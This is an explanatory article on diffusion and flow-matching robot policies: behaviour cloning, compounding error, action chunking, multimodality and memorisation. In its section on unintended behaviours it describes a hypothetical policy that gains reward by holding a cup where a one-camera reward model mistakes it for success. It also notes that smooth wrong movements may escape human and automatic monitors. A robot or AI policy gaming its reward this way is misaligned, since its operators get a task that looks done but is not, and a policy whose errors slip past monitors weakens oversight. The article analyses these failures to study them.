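# Fine-tuning diffusion policies for robot control, and the risk of learning unintended behaviours from demonstrations

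## What is a diffusion policy, and what counts as an unintended behaviour?

A diffusion policy is a neural network that controls a robot by turning random noise, over several steps, into a short sequence of movements. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) took the idea from image generators, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise in the same way, and applied it to robot arms that learn from recordings of a person doing a task. Developers today mostly start with a large network already trained on many robots and tasks, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a few dozen recordings of the job they want done. These recordings also capture the operator's hesitations, the lighting in the room and the position of nearby objects such as napkins, and the network may learn any of these.

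Suppose a laboratory wants a robot arm to put a cup on a saucer. An operator steers the arm through the task 50 times by remote control while a computer logs the camera images, the joint angles and the command sent at every moment. Each log is a *demonstration*. The laboratory wants to use the demonstrations to train a *policy*, a function that maps what the robot observes to its next action. One run of the policy, on the real arm or in simulation, is a *rollout*.

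### Copying an operator

The usual way from demonstrations to a policy is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with actions as the answers. Cut the 50 recordings into pairs, each with an observation $o$ and the operator's action $a$. At ten commands a second and ten seconds a run, that makes 5,000 pairs. Then adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ until its output lies as close as possible to what the operator did:

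$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(o) - a \rVert^2$$

This is the plain regression version, which *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compares with diffusion as the older alternative. The formula includes neither the cup nor the saucer. It measures only how closely the network matches the demonstrated commands, so a close match to a clumsy demonstration counts as much as an equally close match to an elegant one.

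In behaviour cloning, small errors can lead to larger ones once the robot acts on its own predictions. Suppose the arm ends a step one centimetre to the left of where the operator would have put it. The next camera image shows the arm in a position that no demonstration contains, so the next prediction is probably worse, and the one after that worse again. Researchers call this compounding error, and call observations unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*. Ordinary supervised learning, such as labelling photographs, does not have this problem, because a mistake on one picture has no effect on the next.

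*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on how mistakes compound. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the demonstrations cover, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps of acting alone. The first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps, with probability $\epsilon$ at each, and after it the policy may get every remaining step wrong. In a cup rollout of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, one would expect 0.1 mistakes without compounding, but the bound allows 10. This is a worst case, though some problems reach it.

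Their remedy, DAgger, runs the half-trained policy, has the expert supply the right action for every situation that comes up, adds these examples to the data and retrains. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided that the expert could recover from them quickly. The method needs an expert on call throughout training, which is inconvenient with a robot arm. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes the less demanding method of adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries.

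For robots the theory looks worse than $T^2\epsilon$. A robot's actions are continuous quantities, such as positions and angles, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that on some tasks the error grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even where the physical system damps out disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and perfectly consistent. The proof covers every method that learns from expert data alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy. More complicated policies can escape it. In a simulation of their hard case, plain regression drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and a diffusion policy that executed four or eight actions at a time drifted less still. (Sending no commands at all eventually beat every learned policy, since that system settles down if left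 alone. It is a deliberately nasty example.)

### From noise to a movement

A diffusion policy predicts a sequence of actions at once, called an *action chunk*. For the cup, a chunk could be the gripper's next sixteen positions, which cover 1.6 seconds of movement at ten commands a second.

Training starts with a chunk from one of the demonstrations, $A_t^0$, and the observation $O_t$ that went with it. The training program picks a noise level $k$ at random and adds random noise $\varepsilon^k$ of that strength to the chunk, which scrambles the path of the gripper slightly or thoroughly, depending on $k$. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the scrambled chunk, the observation and the value of $k$, and has to output the noise. Its loss is the mean squared error of that guess:

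$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\varepsilon^k,\ \varepsilon_\theta(O_t,\ A_t^0 + \varepsilon^k,\ k)\big)$$

The scrambled chunk minus the noise is the demonstrated chunk, so predicting the noise also means working out the demonstrated movements. The network can do this only if its parameters encode what the operator's movements look like when the cup is where the camera shows it.

On the robot the process runs backwards. The program draws a chunk of pure noise, $A_t^K$, and applies the following update $K$ times, until it arrives at a clean chunk $A_t^0$:

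$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\big(A_t^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\big)$$

$\gamma$ sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract, $\alpha$ rescales the result, and the last term adds a little random noise. All three follow a fixed schedule over the steps. The observation stays the same throughout, so the part of the network that processes images runs only once per chunk. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but needed only 10 denoising steps on the real robot, using a sampling method that skips steps. Generating a chunk took about a tenth of a second on a single Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

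Each update can be read as a gradient descent step towards action sequences that the operator was likely to produce. Chi and colleagues check this by hand in a simple case, where the demonstrator follows the linear rule $a = -Ks$. Here $s$ is the state (say, the cup's distance from the saucer) and $K$ sets how strongly the demonstrator corrects. The best possible network then outputs a quantity proportional to $a + Ks$, the gap between the candidate action and the demonstrator's. Subtracting this output repeatedly moves the candidate to $-Ks$, so the policy copies this simple demonstrator exactly. If an operator habitually overcorrects, $K$ is too large, and the policy learns the same $K$.

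The robot usually executes only the beginning of each chunk before the policy takes a new observation and predicts again. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps worked best for most of the tasks they tested. The arm can jitter with fewer steps, because successive predictions can be inconsistent, and it reacts late with more. In the cup example, eight steps at ten commands a second last 0.8 seconds, so the arm can take up to that long to respond if someone nudges the saucer just after a prediction.

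Predicting actions in chunks greatly improves performance. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that predicted one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of rollouts, and chunked policies in 89.2%. The researchers also built a "delayed" policy, which makes a fresh decision at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It succeeded in 94.0% of rollouts while making as many decisions as the single-step policy. This suggests that the benefit of chunking doesn't depend on making fewer decisions and so having fewer chances to go wrong, which is a common explanation.

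The benefit therefore comes from using an older observation. An earlier camera image was taken when the arm had drifted less, so it looks more like the demonstrations. Their worst-case analysis, which assumes smooth and deterministic physics, supports this. The extra error of a single-step policy over $H$ steps can grow as $2^H$, while chunked and delayed policies share the bound $(k+1)^{H/k}$, where $k$ is the number of steps executed from each chunk or the length of the delay. For $H=100$ and $k=10$, these values are roughly $10^{30}$ and $10^{10}$. Neither is realistic for a real arm, but the reduction is the same for both designs.

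Delay explains only part of the advantage of chunking. On a fiddly simulated task of hanging up a tool, the single-step policy succeeded 28.0% of the time, the delayed one 51.6% and the chunked one 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a kind of averaging. They argue that a chunked policy behaves like an ensemble of predictors because it learns to predict the same action from many different earlier observations.

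Many recent policies use flow matching, a close relative with simpler formulas. Take a noise sample $z$ and a demonstrated chunk $a$, and mix them in proportion $t$, so that $I_t = ta + (1-t)z$ runs in a straight line from noise at $t=0$ to the chunk at $t=1$. The network $b_\theta$ learns the direction of travel along that line:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b_\theta(I_t, t, o) - (a - z)\rVert^2$$

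On the robot, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, use ten such steps to produce a chunk of 50 actions, for robots that take up to 50 commands a second. They describe flow matching as a variant of diffusion, so the name "diffusion policy" fits both. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's most recent actions instead of noise. To explain why one would choose a diffusion policy over regression, Chi and colleagues stress that it can represent several ways of doing the same task, but Pan and colleagues dispute this explanation.

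### Generalist policies and fine-tuning

A network trained from scratch on 50 cup demonstrations has learned from only one cup, one table and one operator. A generalist policy is first trained on many tasks and scenes. Most generalist policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the saucer". *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes their standard parts. A vision encoder turns each image into a list of numerical features. A large language model, called the language backbone, combines those features with the instruction and often with the robot's joint positions. An action module converts the result into commands. Some action modules write out actions as discrete symbols, the way a chatbot writes words, and others compute them directly or use diffusion or flow matching.

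*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its backbone has about 4 billion parameters, including 400 million in the vision encoder, and its flow-matching action module has 860 million. The action module reads the backbone's internal activations, but its error signal does not pass back into the backbone during training. The backbone learns about actions through a separate, more stable task, which is to predict them as discrete symbols. Besides the instruction, π0.7 can take labels for how fast a demonstration went, how good it was on a scale from one to five, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that point. Other generalist policies start from video generators instead of vision-language models.

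The vision encoder and the backbone first learn from images and text on the internet. The policy is then pretrained on robot data, often from many laboratories. The Open X-Embodiment collection, for example, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, according to Li and colleagues. Black and colleagues pretrained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, then fine-tuned it on the target task with between 5 and 100 or more hours of carefully chosen recordings. They use the fine-tuning data to teach a consistent and fluent way of doing the task. Those polished demonstrations contain few mistakes and so teach little about recovering from them, which the policy has to learn from the broader, messier pretraining data.

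Few laboratories have 100 hours of data. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, note that fine-tuning in practice often relies on fewer than 100 demonstrations. They collected roughly 50 for wiping a whiteboard and 100 for putting dishes in a rack, so the cup example, with its 50 demonstrations, is ordinary. Fine-tuning still uses behaviour cloning as its training objective, but it starts from pretrained parameters instead of random ones. It has also become easy to do. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their own robot data, fine-tune the company's latest models on its computers and run the result over the network. The people who record the demonstrations therefore need to know very little about the model that learns from them.

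### Behaviour nobody asked for

An unintended behaviour is one that a policy's developers did not want but that the policy learned from its training data or reward. It can come from habits in the demonstrations, misleading cues in the scene, or a faulty reward.

*Copied habits* are things the demonstrator really did. Suppose the cup operator always stops above the saucer for a second to check the alignment on a screen. The trained arm stops there too, although it has no screen to check. Real data contains similar pauses. In a Libero-90 task about opening a drawer, Lazzati and colleagues found that the human demonstrators halt for several steps on reaching the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current observation cannot tell the first moment of waiting from the last. It learns to choose between waiting and moving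 with some probability, and from there it strays from the demonstrations. Chi and colleagues saw older single-step policies get stuck at such points on real robots.

A policy that predicts chunks of actions can pause for about as long as the human did and then continue. It can finish the task because it copies the human's habit more faithfully. Whether the pause counts as unintended depends on what the developers want, since some tasks, such as pouring a liquid, need one.

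*Shortcuts* are different because nobody demonstrated them. A shortcut is reliance on a cue that went with the right action in training but does not determine it. If a blue napkin lay just behind the saucer in all 50 recordings, then "move towards the napkin" and "move towards the saucer" give the same commands and therefore the same training loss. The policy may rely on either, or on a blend of the two. Camera angle, background and lighting can also be such cues. In *Coffee*, Zeng, Ni and colleagues (2025) warn of these cues and of human idiosyncrasies in diffusion policies, although their experiments concern image generators.

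*Exploitation of a flawed reward* requires a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises the task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generalist policies have begun to learn this way too, and *π∗0.6* (2025) presents one that learns from experience. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that scores how well a rollout carried out the instruction. Suppose the reward model for the cup uses only the final image from one camera. A cup held in the air between that camera and the saucer can look just like a cup standing on the saucer. If the arm happens to reach that pose during practice, training will reinforce it, even if no operator ever demonstrated it and no object in the room prompted it.

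An unintended behaviour differs from a plain failure, in which the policy falls short of what it was trained to do. If the gripper closes a few millimetres early and the cup slips, or compounding error carries the arm past the saucer, a closer fit to good data should help. A policy with an unintended behaviour may already be doing well by the standard of its training. Copying the operator's pause lowers the imitation loss, steering by the napkin does no harm as long as the napkin stays put, and the floating cup receives the full reward. There is no reason to expect further training on the same data or the same reward to remove these behaviours, and the training curves will not show that anything is wrong.

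Drift and a learned shortcut can look identical from outside. A cup might land on the bare table because the policy drifted, or because it relied on the napkin's position after somebody had moved the napkin. A single rollout can't distinguish these causes, but moving the napkin to several places while leaving the saucer alone probably would. If the cup follows the napkin, the policy has learned the wrong target, and if the misses scatter regardless of where the napkin is, the policy is more likely just inaccurate.

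## Why are diffusion models used to choose a robot's actions?

Chi and colleagues introduced diffusion policies in 2023. They argued that people often demonstrate several valid ways of doing the same task, which older policies handle poorly, and that diffusion can generate long action sequences and trains stably. The first argument is still the usual explanation, although later experiments have undermined much of it.

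### Two ways round a post

Suppose a robot has to get past a post at position 0. In half of the demonstrations the operator steers to −1, and in the other half to +1. The camera image before the turn is the same every time. A regression policy has to output a single number $x$ for that image, and its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(x+1)^2+\tfrac12(x-1)^2 = x^2+1$$

The loss is smallest at $x=0$, so the best-trained policy hits the post. Passing safely on either side would double the loss, from 1 to 2. Researchers call data with several clusters of valid actions *multimodal*, and each cluster a mode. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that can reach the same point with its joints bent in different ways. The average of two good sets of joint angles may not reach the point.

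A flow-matching policy starts from a random number and moves it in small steps between $t=0$ and $t=1$. For this example one can work out the ideal direction of movement exactly:

$$b(x,t)=\frac{m-x}{1-t},\qquad m=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x\,t}{(1-t)^2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the average of −1 and +1, weighted by how likely each is to be the demonstrated action behind the noisy value $x$. At $x=0.2$ and $t=0.5$, $m$ is only 0.38, because the noise still makes it hard to tell which action $x$ came from. By $t=0.9$, the same $x$ gives an $m$ of practically 1. A starting number therefore ends at +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the robot passes on each side about half the time.

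Training still uses squared error, and the network still averages. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARS Policy* that the random starting point keeps both options available, since it gives the policy an input that the observation does not contain. If the program always started from exactly 0, the robot would hit the post again.

Real networks also fall short of this ideal because their output changes continuously with their input, so some starting numbers between those that lead left and those that lead right produce actions in between. Datres and colleagues prove that the smoother the map from noise to actions, the fewer well-separated modes it can give substantial probability to. In their simulated navigation tasks, regression never succeeded. A flow policy succeeded in 100% of rollouts with two routes and 99% with four, but in only 47% and 41% on two tasks with sixteen routes,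 although it had learned nearly all of the routes.

### The case in 2023

The robot also has to keep to the side it started towards. A policy that samples each action separately may go left at one moment and right at the next. Predicting a chunk of actions together avoids this, but a chunk of 16 actions for an arm with seven command values contains 112 numbers. Some earlier methods divided the range of possible actions into bins, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of values. Diffusion models already generated images with far more values than this, so Chi and colleagues expected diffusion to handle chunks easily.

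Their argument about stable training was aimed at energy-based policies, which can also represent several modes. Such a policy gives each action an energy $E$ and turns it into a probability:

$$p(a\mid o)=\frac{e^{-E(o,a)}}{Z(o)}$$

The normalising constant $Z$ adds up contributions from all possible actions, so training has to estimate it from samples, and poor estimates make training unstable. A diffusion model instead learns the gradient of $\log p(a\mid o)$ with respect to the action, which does not contain $Z$ because $Z$ does not depend on the action.

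Chi and colleagues tested diffusion policies on 15 tasks from four benchmarks and reported that success rates improved by an average of 46.9% over the best earlier methods. On a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block into an outline and then move away, their policy succeeded in 95% of attempts. LSTM-GMM, a recurrent network that outputs a mixture of bell curves, succeeded in 20%, and an energy-based policy in none. The diffusion policy also flipped a mug the right way round in 18 of 20 trials, while LSTM-GMM failed every time.

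These differences are large, but the methods differed in more than their use of diffusion. No baseline was a plain regression policy with the diffusion policy's network architecture. The diffusion policy also commanded positions while the baselines commanded velocities, because each did best that way. Architecture mattered at least as much as diffusion on a simulated tool-hanging task where the policies received exact object positions. The diffusion policy averaged 87% on that task with a transformer but only 30% with a convolutional network, about the same as LSTM-GMM's 31%.

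The repeated denoising steps also made diffusion slower than regression. Chi and colleagues acknowledged that chunking might not make up for this in tasks that need very rapid control. Newer designs have reduced the computation needed. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a generalist policy with 552 billion parameters that uses flow matching with four steps per chunk and runs its large backbone only once. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) trains its action module to predict the average direction over the whole path from noise to action, so it needs only one pass.

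### Regression with the same network

In December 2025, Pan and colleagues published a previously missing comparison of regression and flow policies. To build the regression policies, they took networks designed for diffusion and flow policies, set the noise and time inputs to zero, and trained the networks to output the action directly. They tested both kinds of policy on 28 benchmarks, covering exact object positions, camera images, 3D point clouds and written instructions. Regression fell more than 5% behind flow on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision.

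They also fine-tuned the generalist policy π0 on Libero, a collection of 130 simulated tasks, once with flow matching and once with regression. Flow matching succeeded in 97.4% of rollouts on the object tasks and 81.6% on the long tasks, compared with 92.6% and 78.0% for regression. Regression was slightly ahead on the spatial tasks, at 97.2% against 95.8%. Elsewhere, some of the gaps depended on the architecture. With one transformer and camera images, regression averaged 87% on a two-armed transport task, while flow matching averaged 77%.

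Flow did have an advantage on the tool-hanging task, which requires very exact positioning. Pan and colleagues tested how much of this advantage came from multimodality and concluded that most of it did not. They sampled many actions from the flow policy at moments when it should have several options, such as when the T-shaped block can be pushed from either side. The actions formed a single cluster each time. For the T-shaped block, they all went to one side, whereas Chi and colleagues had shown a diffusion policy using both sides at a similar moment.

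They next replaced random starting noise with zeros, and then with the average of 64 sampled actions. In the post example either change would cause a crash. Here neither made much difference. Success at tool hanging was 80% with random noise, 78% with zeros and 76% with the averaged action. On the T-block and a kitchen task, the averaged action lowered success by only two percentage points.

Finally, Pan and colleagues recorded new tool-hanging demonstrations with a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so that the same observation always led to the same action. Flow still outperformed regression, by 72% to 64%, but the gap was only 8 points, compared with 20 on the human demonstrations (78% to 58%). They allow for some "hidden" multimodality in the human data. This may account for a good part of flow's advantage on this task, although the new demonstrations could also have been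 easier to learn for other reasons.

Sparse data is one likely reason for the single clusters. Two recordings of a robot approaching a post almost never contain exactly the same image. If a shadow differs slightly between the runs that went left and the runs that went right, a regression policy can learn to go left with one shadow and right with the other, so it never has to average the two directions. In the kitchen task, where people had done the chores in different orders, Pan and colleagues found that regression policies produced about as many different orders as flow policies.

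One might still suspect that taking several steps lets a flow policy switch between actions more abruptly when the observation changes. Pan and colleagues proved a limit on this for single-peaked action distributions. If the learned direction of movement changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the observation, the final action changes by at most

$$L\sqrt{1+\kappa^{-1}}$$

however many steps the program takes. A larger $\kappa$ means a narrower peak. In their measurements it was regression that reacted more sharply to small changes in the observation.

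Datres and colleagues grouped similar moments in the data and estimated how many distinct actions followed. With chunks of 30 actions, the average was 1.03 for Libero, 1.01 for the T-block and 1.23 for the kitchen, so these popular benchmarks contain almost no multimodality. The team then built a real task in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue in either of two ways. There the estimate was 2.27, and the regression policy averaged the two grasps and failed every time.

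### What the extra steps do

Pan and colleagues then looked for the smallest change to regression that would close the gap on precise tasks. Their *minimal iterative policy* runs the same network twice. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\lVert \pi_\theta(o,0,0)-a\rVert^2+\lVert \pi_\theta(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated action and $z$ is random noise. The left-hand term is ordinary regression, because the network sees only the observation $o$. In the right-hand term it also sees a slightly noisy copy of the demonstrated action and has to clean it up. On the robot there is no demonstrated action to copy, so the program makes a guess and feeds it back in without noise:

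$$\hat a_0=\pi_\theta(o,0,0),\qquad \hat a=\pi_\theta(o,\,0.9\,\hat a_0,\,0.9)$$

This policy would hit the post, because its initial guess would be 0 and, with left and right equally likely, the ideal correction would leave it at 0. It still matched flow policies on most of the benchmarks, which is good evidence that representing several modes does not improve a policy's score on those benchmarks.

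Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. These are their average results for tool hanging with one convolutional architecture:

| Policy | Noise during training | Trained on intermediate steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | No | 46% |
| Noise only | Yes | No | 54% |
| Two steps only | No | Yes | 33% |
| Minimal iterative policy | Yes | Yes | 74% |
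| Flow, nine steps | Yes | Yes | 66% |

Predicting an action in two steps, without adding noise during training, did worse than plain regression. The probable reason resembles compounding error. The network's first guess is never perfect, and a network trained only on perfect guesses has not learned to correct a flawed one. Adding noise during training teaches it to make those corrections.

The minimal policy can't safely replace flow in every setting. On a simulated task called Square, with camera images and one of the transformers, its best checkpoint succeeded 90% of the time, but its last five checkpoints averaged 4%, while flow averaged 93%.

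### Plausible actions in unfamiliar situations

Better imitation of the demonstrations does not explain why the extra steps help. In one tool-hanging comparison, Pan and colleagues found that regression had a lower error than flow on held-out demonstrations (0.063 against 0.080) but succeeded in 20% of rollouts, against 76% for flow. The held-out demonstrations contain none of the unfamiliar situations a robot reaches as its errors compound.

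Pan and colleagues therefore disturbed the expert's movements slightly and examined what the policies did next. They use the term *manifold adherence* for the tendency to produce actions that resemble expert actions even when the observation is unfamiliar. To measure it, they find the most similar situations in the training data and collect the expert's actions there as the columns of a matrix $A$. They then calculate how far the policy's action $a$ lies from the nearest weighted combination of those actions:

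$$\min_c\ \lVert a-Ac\rVert_2$$

Flow and the minimal iterative policy had smaller distances than regression, which means they adhered more closely. In the T-block task, a flow policy with more steps also generated more paths that went round the block and fewer that ran straight into it.

The measure is rough, because actions can be close to this manifold and still be wrong. In the post example, the action 0 is a weighted combination of −1 and +1, so driving into the post would count as perfect adherence. Pan and colleagues also tested a policy that blends the expert's actions from the nearest situations, and it hung up the tool in only 12% of rollouts.

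Nobody yet knows why taking several steps improves adherence to the data manifold. A good regression model should also learn the shape of the expert's actions, and Pan and colleagues showed that a simple mathematical account based on regularisation does not explain the difference. Flow matching does not guarantee adherence either. *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* (2026) notes that nothing in the standard method corrects an action that has left the manifold, and proposes a version that provably returns it there within a set time.

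This tendency may make unsafe mistakes harder to notice. If somebody moved the saucer in the cup-placing task to a spot that no demonstration covered, a policy with weak adherence might wobble or stop halfway, and a person standing beside the robot would probably notice. A policy with strong adherence might smoothly lower the cup and release it over the bare table. Because the movement would closely resemble the demonstrations, the wrong action may look as competent as a right one. The same problem would affect automatic monitors that look for unusual movements. This is an inference from the measurements, since Pan and colleagues did not test whether observers could spot mistakes.

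Adherence offers even less protection against copied habits such as the operator's pause above the saucer, because those are expert actions too.

### What remains of the original case

Diffusion still has a clear advantage when several actions are valid and the observation does not determine which to take. Such moments may take up only a small part of a task. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from the robot's recent movements instead of random noise. After brief training on 100 demonstrations, its policy stacked cubes in 86% of simulated rollouts, compared with 28% for flow matching from noise with a convolutional network. In the later MARS project, Jia and colleagues found that this kind of policy tends to settle on a single route where the demonstrations contain four. They trained a small network to add noise mainly where the routes split. On real tasks,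 their policy cut the time to generate an action by 83.2% compared with ordinary flow matching and raised average success by 16.67%.

Driving has many such junctions. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy could represent both left and right turns but drove inconsistently in complex city streets. To address this, the paper adds a regression objective during training, then removes the part of the network used for that objective before the car drives.

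Pretraining on many tasks is probably the strongest remaining practical argument for diffusion. Data from many operators and robots should contain more conflicting actions than 50 recordings by one person, and *X-DiffVLA* (2026) argues for diffusion for this reason. But there is little direct evidence. Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality matters across many tasks, and Datres and colleagues leave the same question open for large collections of real robot data. The near parity on Libero does not settle it either, because the regression version started from π0, which had already been pretrained with flow matching.

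Developers still use several designs. *ActionCache* (2026) describes flow matching as common in recent generalist policies, while *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) also lists direct regression and discrete action symbols among the representative options. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tries to keep the speed of regression while also describing the range of possible actions.

There is also a theoretical case for diffusion. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion reduced drift in a hard case where the expert was perfectly consistent, so the reduction did not depend on multimodality. However, the minimal iterative policy uses no randomness when it runs on the robot, so randomness at that stage cannot explain its success.

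Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, prove a guarantee for demonstrators who do use several strategies. Let $\Delta_h$ be the average distance between the expert's and the policy's distributions of actions at step $h$, measured in situations the expert reached. The probability that their paths differ by at least $\varepsilon$ at some point in $H$ steps is then at most a constant times

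$$H\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Delta_h$$

The constant depends on how well low-level controllers steer the robot back to its intended path. The policy must also learn the distribution accurately. The method adds noise to the observations both during training and on the robot, which many developers do not do. In a simulated drone test, one demonstration with stabilising controllers and strong noise gave better results than ten with neither, although the results varied a lot.

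When these conditions hold, the theorem bounds how much the policy's behaviour can differ from almost any demonstrator's, so the policy will reproduce the demonstrator's bad habits about as often as the demonstrator showed them.

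## Does a policy trained on a few dozen demonstrations memorise or generalise?

A diffusion policy trained from scratch on a few dozen demonstrations seems mostly to memorise. In a new situation it tends to repeat a movement from its training data, and success depends on whether it picks a suitable one. Pretraining seems to weaken this tendency. On very precise tasks, simple recall can't explain how well these policies perform.

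"Generalise" can mean at least three things here. A policy might produce a *new action sequence*, for instance by moving the cup to a saucer that stands between two spots covered by the demonstrations. It might *choose an old sequence correctly in a new scene*, for instance by repeating the right movement after somebody changes the tablecloth. Or it might manage a *new task*, such as putting the cup on a shelf when every demonstration used a saucer.

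Fine-tuned generalist policies struggle even to choose the right object. When *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped two objects, five of six models reached almost exclusively for the place where the requested object had stood during training. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that carried out two instructions separately but failed when a single new instruction combined them.

### The cup-grasping experiment

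Diffusion policies often have over 100 million parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations. Developers also keep training them long after the loss on unseen demonstrations starts to rise. Such a rise normally means that a network is overfitting, or learning its examples too exactly to cope with new ones. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these policies work because they overfit. In this account, the policy finds the training image most similar to the current one and recalls the actions paired with it, like a lookup table.

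They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in 30 evenly spaced positions. They left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. Each position had only one demonstration, so the data never contained two different answers for the same scene. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. After checking that it could reproduce all 30 demonstrations, the team ran four kinds of test:

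- They put the cup between training positions.
- They moved it slowly from one training position to another through the empty square.
- They moved it slowly out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left it at a training position but added objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

A policy that generates new movements should blend neighbouring demonstrations in the first test, get worse as the cup moves away from familiar positions, and behave erratically when it receives a picture of a cat. To check this, He and colleagues defined a similarity score:

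$$S = 1-\frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})}$$

Here $\tau^{(r)}$ is the path the policy produced, $\tau^{(1)}$ and $\tau^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest demonstrated paths, and $s$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If the two demonstrated paths are 10 cm apart and the new path runs halfway between them, $S$ is 0.5. If the new path stays 2 mm from one of them, $S$ is 0.98.

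The policy almost exactly repeated a demonstration in every kind of test. When the cup was between four training positions, the policy followed the demonstration for one of them. With distractions in the scene, it mostly produced the same one or two movements. When given pictures of a cat and a dog, it also produced a movement from the training data.

The score measures only recall, so a policy that repeats the wrong demonstration scores as highly as one that repeats the right one. In the cat test, the wrist camera apparently still showed the real scene, so the test is less extreme than it sounds. The policy recalls one chunk of actions at a time, so it can switch from one demonstration to another when the cup moves. The full rollout can therefore differ from every demonstration even if each chunk is copied from one.

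### Why small datasets encourage memorising

The training objective itself favours memorising. Suppose the data contain $N$ demonstrated chunks $a_1,\dots,a_N$ for the same observation. For a flow-matching policy, the best possible guess at the clean chunk behind a noisy one, $x$, is a weighted average:

$$m(x,t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,a_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-t\,a_i\rVert^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right)$$

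As $t$ approaches 1, the denominator shrinks and the closest demonstration gets almost all the weight, so the process ends on a demonstrated chunk. The earlier example of the robot and the post is the case $N=2$. A network that minimised this loss perfectly could only repeat its data. He et al. cite earlier work that found the same for image generators. The loss doesn't constrain the policy's actions for observations missing from the data, so those actions depend on the network.

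Network size and the amount of data both affect how close training gets to this optimum. He and colleagues illustrated this with small diffusion models that had to generate points on the outline of a star:

| | Small dataset | Large dataset (100,000 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (about 146 parameters) | Erratic points | Roughly a hexagon |
| Large network (about 9.5 million parameters) | Copies of the training points | The whole star |

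They place diffusion policies in the bottom left cell and large image generators in the bottom right. The spacing of the data also matters. When they repeated the exercise with an ellipse, the large network filled in the outline where training points were close together but not across larger gaps. By analogy, a policy might learn to interpolate between 30 cup positions within a few centimetres of each other, but might not if the 30 were spread over a whole table.

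### Can a real lookup table do the job?

If the policy works like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should do about as well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). An encoder network turns the camera images and the gripper's position into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for two altered versions of the same moment and dissimilar lists for different moments. ALT then stores the list for every moment in the demonstrations. On the robot, it encodes the current observation, finds the most similar stored moment and executes the actions that followed it. If the similarity of even the best match falls below a set threshold, ALT flags the scene as out-of-distribution.

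ALT and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time in familiar scenes, while a lookup based on raw pixels succeeded 63.3% of the time. ALT needed about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 megabytes of storage, while the diffusion policy needed 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes. In seven altered scenes with the cup at a training position, the diffusion policy recalled the wrong demonstration twice. ALT found the right demonstration in five of these scenes and flagged the other two. It flagged all seven when it used a stricter threshold and did not take the gripper position as input.

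These results show that recall is enough to grasp this cup, but a diffusion policy could match ALT's success without working the same way. The similarity scores are more direct evidence of whether the policy memorises. The workshop version of *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* adds two simulated benchmarks and concedes that ALT probably won't scale to large datasets.

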